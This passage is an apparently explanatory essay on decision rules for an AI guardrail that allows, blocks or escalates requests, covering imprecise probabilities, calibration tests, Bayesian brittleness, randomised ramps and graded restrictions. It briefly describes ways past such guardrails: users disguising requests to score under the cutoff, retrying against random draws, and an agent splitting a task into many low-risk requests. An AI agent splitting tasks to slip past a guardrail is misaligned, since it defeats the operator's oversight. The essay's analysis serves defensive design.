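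The 0.992-unit reviewer is never the best choice, because at every probability, either allowing or blocking has an expected loss of 0.99 or less. The worst-case rule still picks the reviewer. But choosing at random, with a 99% chance of blocking and a 1% chance of allowing, is better than the reviewer because its expected loss is exactly 0.99 at every probability. Troffaes raises the same objection to maximality, using bets on a coin.

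Losses that neither action affects can also change which action the worst-case rule picks. Suppose the operator loses a further 200 units on every harmless request, whatever the guardrail does. The worst case for both actions is now the bottom of the range, where allowing loses 199.4 units and blocking loses 199.8, so the rule allows the request. An operator can avoid this by minimising her worst-case regret instead, as Rothblum and Yona do. For a single request, this is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range with the cutoff. Here the midpoint is exactly 1%, and each action could be 0.4 units worse than the other.

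### Allow, block or escalate

A three-way rule allows a request if its whole probability range is below the cutoff, blocks it if the whole range is above, and otherwise escalates it to a person. C. K. Chow studied a similar option in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. His machine could "reject" a character, or decline to name it, when even the most likely answer was too doubtful.

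Suppose a reviewer always finds out whether a request is harmful, at a cost of c. Reviewing is better than allowing if c is less than p × b, and better than blocking if c is less than (1 − p) × a. Escalation therefore pays when

**c / b < p < 1 − c / a.**

No probability satisfies this condition unless c is below ab / (a + b), which is 0.99 units for the guardrail. If both errors have a loss of 1, the condition becomes Chow's rule, which is to escalate when the more likely outcome has a probability below 1 − c.

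| Cost of a review | Chance of harm at which escalation pays |
|---|---|
| 0.99 units or more | None |
| 0.9 units | 0.91% to 10% |
| 0.4 units | 0.40% to 60% |
| 0.1 units | 0.10% to 90% |

This condition doesn't include the width of the range. If a request's chance of harm is exactly 2%, the choice between blocking and allowing it is clear, but a 0.4-unit review would still save 0.58 units, because most such requests are harmless and the reviewer can tell which. An expert who can only say where p lies within a range is worth much less. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%, learning it exactly saves 0.1 units on average. The three-way rule therefore escalates the wrong requests unless its boundaries are set according to what the person can find out and what that costs.

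The rule also replaces one sharp boundary with two. If every range extends 0.4 percentage points either side of a best estimate, raising the estimate from 0.599% to 0.601% switches the decision from allowing to escalating. If each review uses 0.4 units and the reviewer makes no mistakes, allowing a request near this boundary that should have been escalated loses about 0.19 units, however small the error that caused it.

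When the burden of a review, c, is small, less is at stake at the break-even boundaries. A flip at the lower boundary exchanges c units of expected harm for c units of reviewing, whereas a flip at the original cutoff exchanges 0.99 units of expected harm for 0.99 units of wrongful blocking. If c is 0.1, wrongly allowing 1,000 requests at the lower boundary lets through about one harm, compared with ten at the original cutoff. Wrongly blocking 1,000 requests at the upper boundary stops about 100 harmless ones, compared with 990 at the original cutoff. If c is 0.9, the 1,000 allowed requests would still contain about nine harms. The operator's regret grows almost as fast with distance from the lower boundary as it did from the original cutoff, at 99 units per unit of probability instead of 100, so the people affected gain more than she does.

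### Forecasts that pass only some calibration tests

Calibration tests can also determine which probabilities a user should consider. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who knows only that a forecaster has passed certain tests. Let p be the true frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast q. Each test assigns a weight to every forecast value, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average of p − q over all cases is zero. The user considers every pattern of true frequencies under which the forecaster would pass the same tests, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected payoff across those patterns is highest.

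With no tests, the decision maker ignores the forecasts and takes the safest fixed action. If the forecaster passes every possible test, p must equal q and she can trust the forecasts. If the forecaster passes only some tests, she does best to replace each forecast with the frequency it has under the worst pattern, then act as if that frequency were correct. A standard optimisation finds these frequencies when the number of tests is finite.

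If the tests sort forecasts into bins and require an average error of zero in each bin, the user should replace each forecast with its bin's average. In the worst pattern, all the cases in a bin have the same frequency, so the differences between their forecasts give no information. Suppose one bin holds all the guardrail's forecasts from 0.5% to 2%, and their average is 0.9%. The operator should then allow every request in that bin, even one with a forecast of 1.8%.

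The policy changes abruptly once the tests include those for decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best worst-case policy is then to trust the forecasts. Expected payoffs depend only on the average frequency among the cases that get the same action, and decision calibration makes that equal to the average forecast. Trusting the forecasts therefore earns exactly what they imply under every pattern that passes the tests. One such pattern is that all the forecasts are right, and no other policy can earn more under it. Adding further tests doesn't change the result.

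Trusting the forecasts can still be a mistake under the actual pattern, because opposite errors can cancel out among cases that get the same action. The theorem shows only that a user who knows nothing beyond the test results has no safer policy. It also requires the forecaster to pass the tests exactly, which no finite sample can establish.

The experiments use a weaker test that many models pass without special effort. If a network with a linear last layer minimises squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues trained such networks to forecast daily demand for shared bicycles and house prices in California. The decisions were which of three staffing levels to provide and which of three amounts to invest. They compared trusting the forecasts with the cautious worst-case policy, first on ordinary test data and then on data whose outcomes they had altered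 to hurt one policy as much as the weaker test allowed.

| Average payoff | Bicycles: trust | Bicycles: cautious | Houses: trust | Houses: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered to hurt the cautious policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Altered to hurt trust | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Caution lowers the payoff by 2% to 4% on ordinary data and raises it by 5% to 7% on data altered to penalise trusting the forecasts. Someone unsure which of the two she faces should prefer the cautious policy only if she thinks the probability of altered data is above 37% for bicycles or 45% for houses. Those are high probabilities for a pattern designed to do as much damage as possible, so these results favour caution mainly where somebody might be exploiting the forecasts.

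### Foolish sequences of choices

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has ranges of probability, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. Suppose a woman's evidence about rain tomorrow supports any probability from 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses her $10 if it rains and wins her $15 otherwise. Bet B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

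Anybody who assigns a single probability to rain will take at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if that probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. With the range, E-admissibility permits her to refuse A because rain might be 80% likely, and then to refuse B because it might be only 10% likely. If she refuses both, she gets nothing, whereas taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

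The worst-case rule avoids this if she plans ahead. If she takes only A, her worst expected result is a loss of $5, so after taking A she will also take B. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose worst expected result is a loss of $7.50. She therefore takes A and then B. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that his argument fails against this rule. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that the argument fails against the rule for every range, if she is sure that she will remember her choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally. He also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still permit refusing both bets.

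Defenders of those rules question whether it is so bad to let her refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that the objection assumes too much about rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats their point that similar reasoning would show that any two goods can be ranked. Always using the midpoint of the range would also prevent her from refusing both bets, but Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it would be odd for it to fix exact betting odds.

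The problem is easier to avoid in software than in a person, because a programmer can choose a plan for the whole sequence at the start. Taking both bets yields $5 more than refusing both, whatever the probability, so all four rules exclude refusing both when they are applied to plans instead of single bets. But the programmer has to know in advance which decisions belong in the same plan.

### Evidence that widens the range

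New evidence can widen a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be. Theorists call this *dilation*. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, a statement X has a probability between 10% and 80%. Someone writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then hides which side is heads and tosses the coin. Before anyone looks, the probability of heads is 50%. If the coin shows "X", it has landed heads exactly if X is true, so the probability of heads becomes 10% to 80%. If it shows "not X", the probability of heads becomes 20% to 90%.

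This can give information a negative value. Suppose a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Before looking, its expected profit is $1. After looking, its worst-case expected loss is $3 if the coin shows "X" and $2 if it shows "not X", so someone who follows the worst-case rule won't buy it. If she knows this beforehand, she should be willing to pay almost $1 to avoid seeing the coin. But with a single probability, an undistorted forecast never has negative value to someone who applies her own break-even cutoff.

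The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a partial defence. The writing on the coin is irrelevant only to a committee member who thinks X is exactly 50% likely. The others each update correctly, and their opinions spread out because they disagree about what the writing means. This explains the wider range, but she still loses the dollar. She could avoid the loss by committing, before she looks at the coin, to buying the ticket whatever it shows, since that plan has an expected profit of $1 for every probability of X.

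### Where the range comes from

If most ranges include the cutoff, E-admissibility and maximality give no guidance about most requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a good theory of belief should be able to represent options that nobody can rank. Even if that is right about belief, a guardrail has to do something with every request, so it needs a default action or a reviewer. The worst-case rule always gives a decision, but the decision may not be useful. If every range extended ten percentage points above the best estimate, the rule would block all one million requests.

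The choice of endpoints can also be arbitrary. For a range that starts at 0.6%, the worst-case rule allows the request if the upper end is 1.00% and blocks it if it is 1.01%. The operator now has two numbers that could be slightly wrong instead of one, and the decision depends almost entirely on the upper one.

Like Fishburn and colleagues, Kamiński, Jakubczyk and Szufel (2017) look for the smallest change in the probabilities that would alter the best choice, rather than choosing a range first. *A framework for sensitivity analysis of decision trees* applies this method to a whole sequence of decisions and chance events. A user can mark some probabilities as more doubtful than others, so that the probability for a coin toss stays fixed while a guess about a customer can vary widely. The user must still judge whether an error as large as the smallest change is plausible, but she doesn't have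 to defend exact endpoints for a range.

*Robust Bayesian analysis* starts with a range of prior probabilities and checks whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. Suppose reasonable priors for a request's chance of harm run from 0.3% to 3%, and the operator then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the request is harmless. The posteriors run from 0.03% to 0.31%, so she can allow the request without settling on a prior. But if she starts with a range from 0 to 100%, no such evidence will narrow it, because a prior of 100% stays at 100%. Walley answered that total ignorance is a poor starting point for practical problems, and that a slightly narrower range can still lead to useful conclusions.

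### Bayesian brittleness

Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed in papers from 2013 onwards that a range of models can be a much worse problem than a range of priors. They used the term *brittleness* for their finding that, under broad conditions, two almost indistinguishable models can produce opposite posteriors from the same data.

As a simplified example, suppose a request has a 1% prior chance of being harmful, and its exact text has a probability of 10⁻¹² whether or not it is harmful. The text is then no evidence either way, so the posterior is also 1%. Moving a probability of 10⁻⁹ from other texts to this one in the model for harmful requests makes the text about 1,000 times as likely if the request is harmful, which raises the posterior to 91%. No practical test could detect such a small change. Making the same change to the model for harmless requests instead lowers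 the posterior to about 0.001%. If the operator considers every model this close to her own, her posterior ranges from almost zero to 91%.

The example depends on choosing the change after seeing the text. Someone who had to choose it beforehand would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of picking the text that turns up, and for nearly all other texts the posterior would hardly move. Brittleness is therefore a weak reason to expect large errors from an ordinary predictor, but a strong reason not to compute a worst case over all models close to the current one, because that worst case may be nearly the same for every request.

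Using less precise data also helps. If the operator sorts texts into broad categories, each with a probability of at least 1% under both models, moving 10⁻⁹ of probability changes the odds of harm by no more than about one part in ten million. But she loses the information in the exact wording, which may be a lot when the danger lies in one unusual line of a long request.

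## Gradual and randomised decision rules

With a sharp cutoff, the guardrail allows a request predicted at 0.99% and blocks one predicted at 1.01%. It could instead allow requests with a probability that falls gradually as the predicted risk rises. Suppose it allows everything up to 0.5%, blocks everything above 1.5%, and between the two allows a request with probability

(1.5% − q) / 1%.

This rule is a *linear ramp*. It allows a request predicted at 0.99% with probability 51%, and one predicted at 1.01% with probability 49%. If L is the steepness of the ramp (1 divided by its width), then for a distortion d

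**change in the probability of allowing a request ≤ L × d.**

Here L is 1/0.01 = 100, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the prediction changes the probability of allowing the request by at most 10 percentage points. This limit doesn't prevent bad decisions when the error is large. For example, if the predictor gives a 0.4% chance of harm for a request whose true chance is 50%, the guardrail allows it under either rule.

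Economists use a different gradual rule, the *quantal response*, to describe people who make slight errors in choosing their actions. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) traces it back to Luce in 1959. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(−β × its expected loss), where a higher β means fewer errors and the rule approaches a sharp cutoff as β grows. With two actions,

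probability of allowing = 1 / (1 + e^(β(a + b)(q − t))).

This S-shaped *logistic* curve is steepest at the cutoff, where its slope is β(a + b)/4, so β = 4 gives the guardrail the same maximum steepness as the ramp. But the logistic rule always leaves some chance of either decision. With β = 4, it allows 1.8% of requests predicted at 2% and blocks 1.8% of those with no predicted risk.

### Errors shared by every request

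A gradual rule doesn't reduce the total effect of an error that shifts every prediction equally. The guardrail can carry out the ramp by drawing a random cutoff between 0.5% and 1.5% for each request and applying it sharply. If requests have the same density ρ throughout this range and just beyond it, a shift of d flips a share ρ × d of decisions at any one cutoff, and therefore the same share on average across all the cutoffs. The same is true of any gradual rule if the density is flat wherever its random cutoffs can fall.

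If the predictor understates every risk by 0.1 percentage points, the sharp rule allows 5,000 more requests in a million. The ramp raises the probability of allowing by 10 percentage points for about 50,000 requests, so it also allows 5,000 more on average. Both rules let through about 52 more harms, and the ramp only spreads the effect over ten times as many requests.

### Errors concentrated near the cutoff

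The ramp does reduce the influence of a predictor that concentrates its distortion. Under a sharp rule, tiny errors can reverse the decisions closest to the cutoff, so such a predictor's influence is of order ε^(1/3). On the ramp, a tiny error changes the probability of a decision only slightly, wherever the request lies in the band.

For a given mean square, errors have the largest average size when they are all equal. The predictor therefore does best to understate every risk in the band by the same amount, δ. If the band has width w, it contains a share ρw of requests, and the average excess log loss is about ρw × δ² / (2t(1 − t)). Setting this equal to ε gives δ. Each probability then rises by δ/w, so the share of decisions changed is ρw × δ/w = ρδ, or

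**largest influence ≈ √(2t(1 − t)ερ / w).**

With ε = 10⁻⁶, ρ = 5 and w = 0.01, this is √(0.0000099) = 0.0031, or about 3,100 requests in a million. The predictor reaches this value by understating each risk in the band by 0.063 percentage points.

| Average excess log loss (nats) | Decisions changed per million, sharp rule | Decisions changed per million, ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 11,400 | 3,100 |
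| 10⁻⁹ | 1,140 | 99 |
| 10⁻¹² | 114 | 3.1 |

The same limit makes it less rewarding for users to disguise requests. When 20,000 users disguised requests with a 1.0% to 1.4% chance of harm so that they scored just under 1%, the sharp rule allowed all of them. With the ramp, the same disguise raises the average probability of being allowed from 30% to 50%, so only about 4,000 more get through. However, users anywhere in the band now gain a little from lowering their scores, including those the sharp rule would have allowed anyway. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) shows that when people adapt to a rule, the best randomised classifier can be more accurate than the best sharp one, but only under certain conditions.

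### The price of smoothing

Even with exact predictions, the ramp allows some requests above the break-even cutoff and blocks some below it. A cutoff at distance s from break-even adds an average loss of (a + b) × ρ × s²/2. For cutoffs spread evenly over a band of width w centred on break-even, s² averages w²/12, so

**price of the ramp = (a + b) × ρ × w² / 24.**

For the guardrail, this is 100 × 5 × 0.0001/24 = 0.00208 units per request, or about 2,100 per million requests. Over those million requests, the ramp allows as many as the sharp rule, but about 21 more of the allowed requests are harmful.

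This loss is higher than the 1,300 units of regret that the worst concentrated distortion could cause under the sharp rule at ε = 10⁻⁶, so an operator who counts only her own losses should keep the sharp cutoff. The argument for the ramp is that it limits the harm such a distortion can do to others. Under the sharp rule, that distortion adds about 127 harms. With the ramp, the predictor can add about 31 and the ramp itself adds 21, for a total of about 52.

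With a more accurate predictor, the same ramp can do more harm than it prevents. At ε = 10⁻⁹, the worst distortion adds 11.5 harms under the sharp rule, compared with about 22 under the ramp. Narrowing the band to 0.9%–1.1% reduces the total to about three. The band should therefore shrink as the predictor improves.

If the guardrail must not exceed 1%, the ramp has to lie below that limit. A band from 0.5% to 1% has the same loss of 2,100 units, and a concentrated distortion can change about 3,900 decisions. This band blocks everything predicted above 1%, but cases whose risk is understated can still get through, so the operator would also need a safety margin.

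The logistic rule with the same maximum steepness adds more loss than the ramp because of its long tails. If the density is 5 from zero to well above the cutoff, the added loss is about 4,900 units per million. In the earlier example with two groups of requests, at 0.1% and 5%, the ramp adds no loss because both groups lie outside the band. The logistic rule blocks 2.7% of the safer group, which adds about 21,500 units per million.

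### When a random choice has the lowest worst-case regret

A gradual rule can also suit an operator who cares only about her own losses, if she wants to limit her worst-case regret. Suppose the true frequency of harm among requests predicted at 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. Whether she allows them all or blocks them all, she could lose up to 0.5 units a request more than if she had done the opposite. If she allows a random half and blocks the rest, she loses at most 0.25 units a request more than she would have with the better of those two choices.

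Repeating the calculation for other predictions, each with a possible error of 0.5 percentage points, gives exactly the ramp from 0.5% to 1.5%. Rothblum and Yona's adjustment leaves the cutoff at 1% in this case, because it compares only sharp cutoffs. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) attribute the general form of the ramp to Charles Manski.

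The problem is harder when the data also contain chance errors. Suppose a government is considering a policy that another country has tried. The estimated benefit there is 1, with a standard error of 1, and the true benefits in the two countries may differ by up to 2. More data from the other country would shrink the standard error but not the possible difference between countries. If this possible difference is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is a sharp cutoff on the estimate. Here the difference can be as large as 2 standard errors, and no sharp cutoff is optimal. The best linear ramp raises the probability of adopting the policy from 0 at an estimate of −1.88 to 1 at an estimate of +1.88, so with an estimate of 1 the government should adopt it with probability 77%.

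This ramp is one of infinitely many optimal rules. Another follows a bell curve's cumulative probabilities and gives a 79% chance of recommending the policy. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) explains that this rule is equivalent to adding random noise to the estimate and then applying a sharp cutoff. If the estimate were 2, the chance would be 100% under the linear ramp and 95% under the other rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the linear ramp because it randomises over the narrowest range of estimates, and governments may be reluctant to give a policy to a random part of the population.

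When the only uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, their conclusion reverses. For any gradual rule, some sharp cutoff does at least as well whatever the true benefit is, and better for some values. This assumes that a loss twice as large is twice as bad. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that if rules are instead judged by their average *squared* regret, which gives large losses disproportionate weight, the rule with the smallest worst case is always gradual.

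*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) points out that treating only part of a population also produces evidence. This would help the guardrail's operator, who otherwise never sees what blocked requests would have done. With the ramp, she would allow about 6,250 of the 25,000 requests with predicted risks between 1% and 1.5%. She would expect about 73 harms among them if the predictions were right, and about 49 if the true risks were a third lower.

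### Decision calibration when users respond gradually

Gradual responses can also make a predictor easier to test. Zhao and colleagues' decision calibration covers users whose losses depend linearly on what the predictor forecasts. That covers all users when the predictor forecasts the probability of every outcome, but it excludes some when the outcome is a quantity, such as next year's income, and the predictor reports only the average. A risk-averse investor, for example, needs to know more than her average income, because she minds losing £10,000 more than she enjoys gaining it.

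Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, handle nonlinear losses by having the predictor forecast many features of the outcome. Suppose each extra pound is worth less to a user once her income y passes some level c, which differs between users. Each user can calculate her expected benefit from the average of y and the average of the smaller of y and c. But to serve users with every possible c, the predictor must forecast infinitely many features, including a separate average for each c.

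Decision calibration is hard to verify when users switch abruptly between actions. Tang and colleagues prove that, even with two actions, distinguishing a perfectly decision-calibrated predictor from one with a fixed error takes at least on the order of √d cases, where d is the number of features. With infinitely many features, no finite number of cases is enough.

Their proof uses d different predictions, each of which misses the outcome by the same small amount in one of two opposite directions. In the first version, a coin toss decides the direction every time, so the predictions are right on average. In the second, each prediction has a fixed direction of error. Some user's sharp rule then separates the predictions that miss one way from those that miss the other, so the errors don't cancel within her groups. A tester can distinguish the two versions only by seeing the same prediction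 at least twice, which takes about √d cases by the reasoning of the birthday problem (23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday).

The user in this example is almost indifferent between her actions, because their predicted losses differ by at most about 1/√d on a scale from 0 to 1. A sharp rule still switches completely from one action to the other. Under a quantal response with β = 10 and a million features, she would choose a given action with probability 50.25% for one group of predictions and 49.75% for the other, so the bias would barely affect her.

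For users who respond in this way, the number of cases needed to detect a decision-calibration error doesn't depend on the number of features. It grows with the number of actions and with β⁴/τ², where τ is the smallest error the test must detect. Tang and colleagues also give an algorithm that repairs the predictor without increasing its squared error. It repeatedly finds a large error and corrects each prediction in proportion to the user's probability of taking each action. The number of cases it needs grows with 1/τ⁴, compared with 1/τ⁶ for their adaptation of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm.

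After the repair, a user with K actions can't reduce her loss by more than 2τ + (ln K + 1)/β by adopting another user's gradual rule. The second term, which Tang and colleagues take from *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), limits the extra loss from smoothing. The limit is loose, since for two actions this extra loss is at most 0.28/β and the formula gives 1.69/β. Doubling β halves this limit but multiplies the number of cases the test needs by 16. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* proves similar guarantees for receivers who respond gradually to a forecaster with its own interests.

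The lower bound applies only to testing whether a predictor is decision-calibrated. A decision-calibrated predictor can be built without any test, for example by always reporting the average outcome. These results are of little use for the guardrail, because it forecasts a single probability.

### Objections to leaving decisions to chance

If the guardrail makes a new random draw for every request, a user can keep trying. A request predicted at 1.4% has a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt, and a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 22 attempts. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta raise the same objection using the example of a spam filter that rejects a message 99% of the time, so a spammer who sends hundreds of copies can expect some to arrive. They add that random classifiers are harder to test and debug.

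One remedy is to calculate the draw for each request from its text with a *hash function*, which turns text into a number that looks random. The same request then always gets the same answer, but an extra space changes the number, so a user can still retry with slight variations. Cotter and colleagues suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group one draw. Someone then has to decide which requests count as similar, and larger groups make the overall results less predictable.

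Fixed draws also treat similar cases very differently. Suppose one request has a prediction of 0.999% and another 1.001%. With separate draws, the guardrail makes different decisions on them half the time. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that this method can be almost as unfair to similar cases as tossing a coin for each, even if the original probabilities were nearly equal. The steepness limit keeps the two requests' probabilities of being blocked close together, but that may do little for the person whose request is blocked.

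Using one random cutoff for all requests avoids this. The two requests then get different decisions only 0.2% of the time, when the cutoff falls between them. But the number of requests allowed from the band's 50,000 becomes much less predictable, with a standard deviation of about 14,400 instead of about 90 with separate draws. The guardrail also has a sharp cutoff again, which users can find by experimenting. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which similar requests are likely, but not certain, to share a draw.

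Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery if they consider the procedure fair, whatever their own result. Such acceptance seems more likely when a lottery assigns school places than when a guardrail refuses requests at random, because users may reasonably expect a reason for a refusal.

### Graded actions

An operator can often respond gradually without randomising, by changing how much she permits. For example, a guardrail might let an agent read a file but not edit it, or it might delay a payment or log a program's actions more closely.

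In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, the legal scholar Kolber (2016) compares gradual rules to a dimmer and sharp ones to an ordinary light switch. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, but selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. A flat $100 fine for speeding creates a similar jump at the speed limit, and charging $10 for each mile per hour over the limit largely removes it. Kolber accepts that sharp lines can be cheaper to apply, give people clearer notice and leave officials less discretion. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* discusses further practical and doctrinal obstacles to smoothing the law.

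Suppose the guardrail can restrict a request by any amount x from 0 (full permission) to 1 (a complete block). If a harmful request causes a loss of 99 × (1 − x) and a harmless one a loss of x, restricting a request by x has the same expected loss as blocking it with probability x. The ramp still adds 2,100 units of expected loss per million requests, but repeating a request no longer helps a user get it through, and similar requests get similar treatment.

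Partial restrictions do better if the first precautions are the cheapest and most effective. Suppose the losses are 99 × (1 − x)² and x². A half restriction then removes three-quarters of the loss from a harmful request, and costs a harmless one only a quarter of a unit. Minimising the expected loss gives

**x / (1 − x) = odds of harm / odds at the cutoff.**

The best restriction is 9% when the chance of harm is 0.1%, 50% when it is 1% and 84% when it is 5%. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.495 units, half the loss from allowing or blocking outright. The best rule is now gradual, so smoothing adds no expected loss. If the predicted chance of harm is 0.9% when the true chance is 1.1%, the restriction falls from 52% to 47%, which adds about 0.005 units of expected loss. The same error adds 0.1 units under the sharp rule.

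Many actions are harder to allow in part. The guardrail can't partly send an email, and delaying it reduces the risk only if someone uses the time to check or cancel the request. Partial permission may also be enough to cause all of the harm, for example if the one file an agent is allowed to read contains a password. An agent could also split a large task into many small requests that each get nearly full permission, so the operator would have to limit their combined risk as well.
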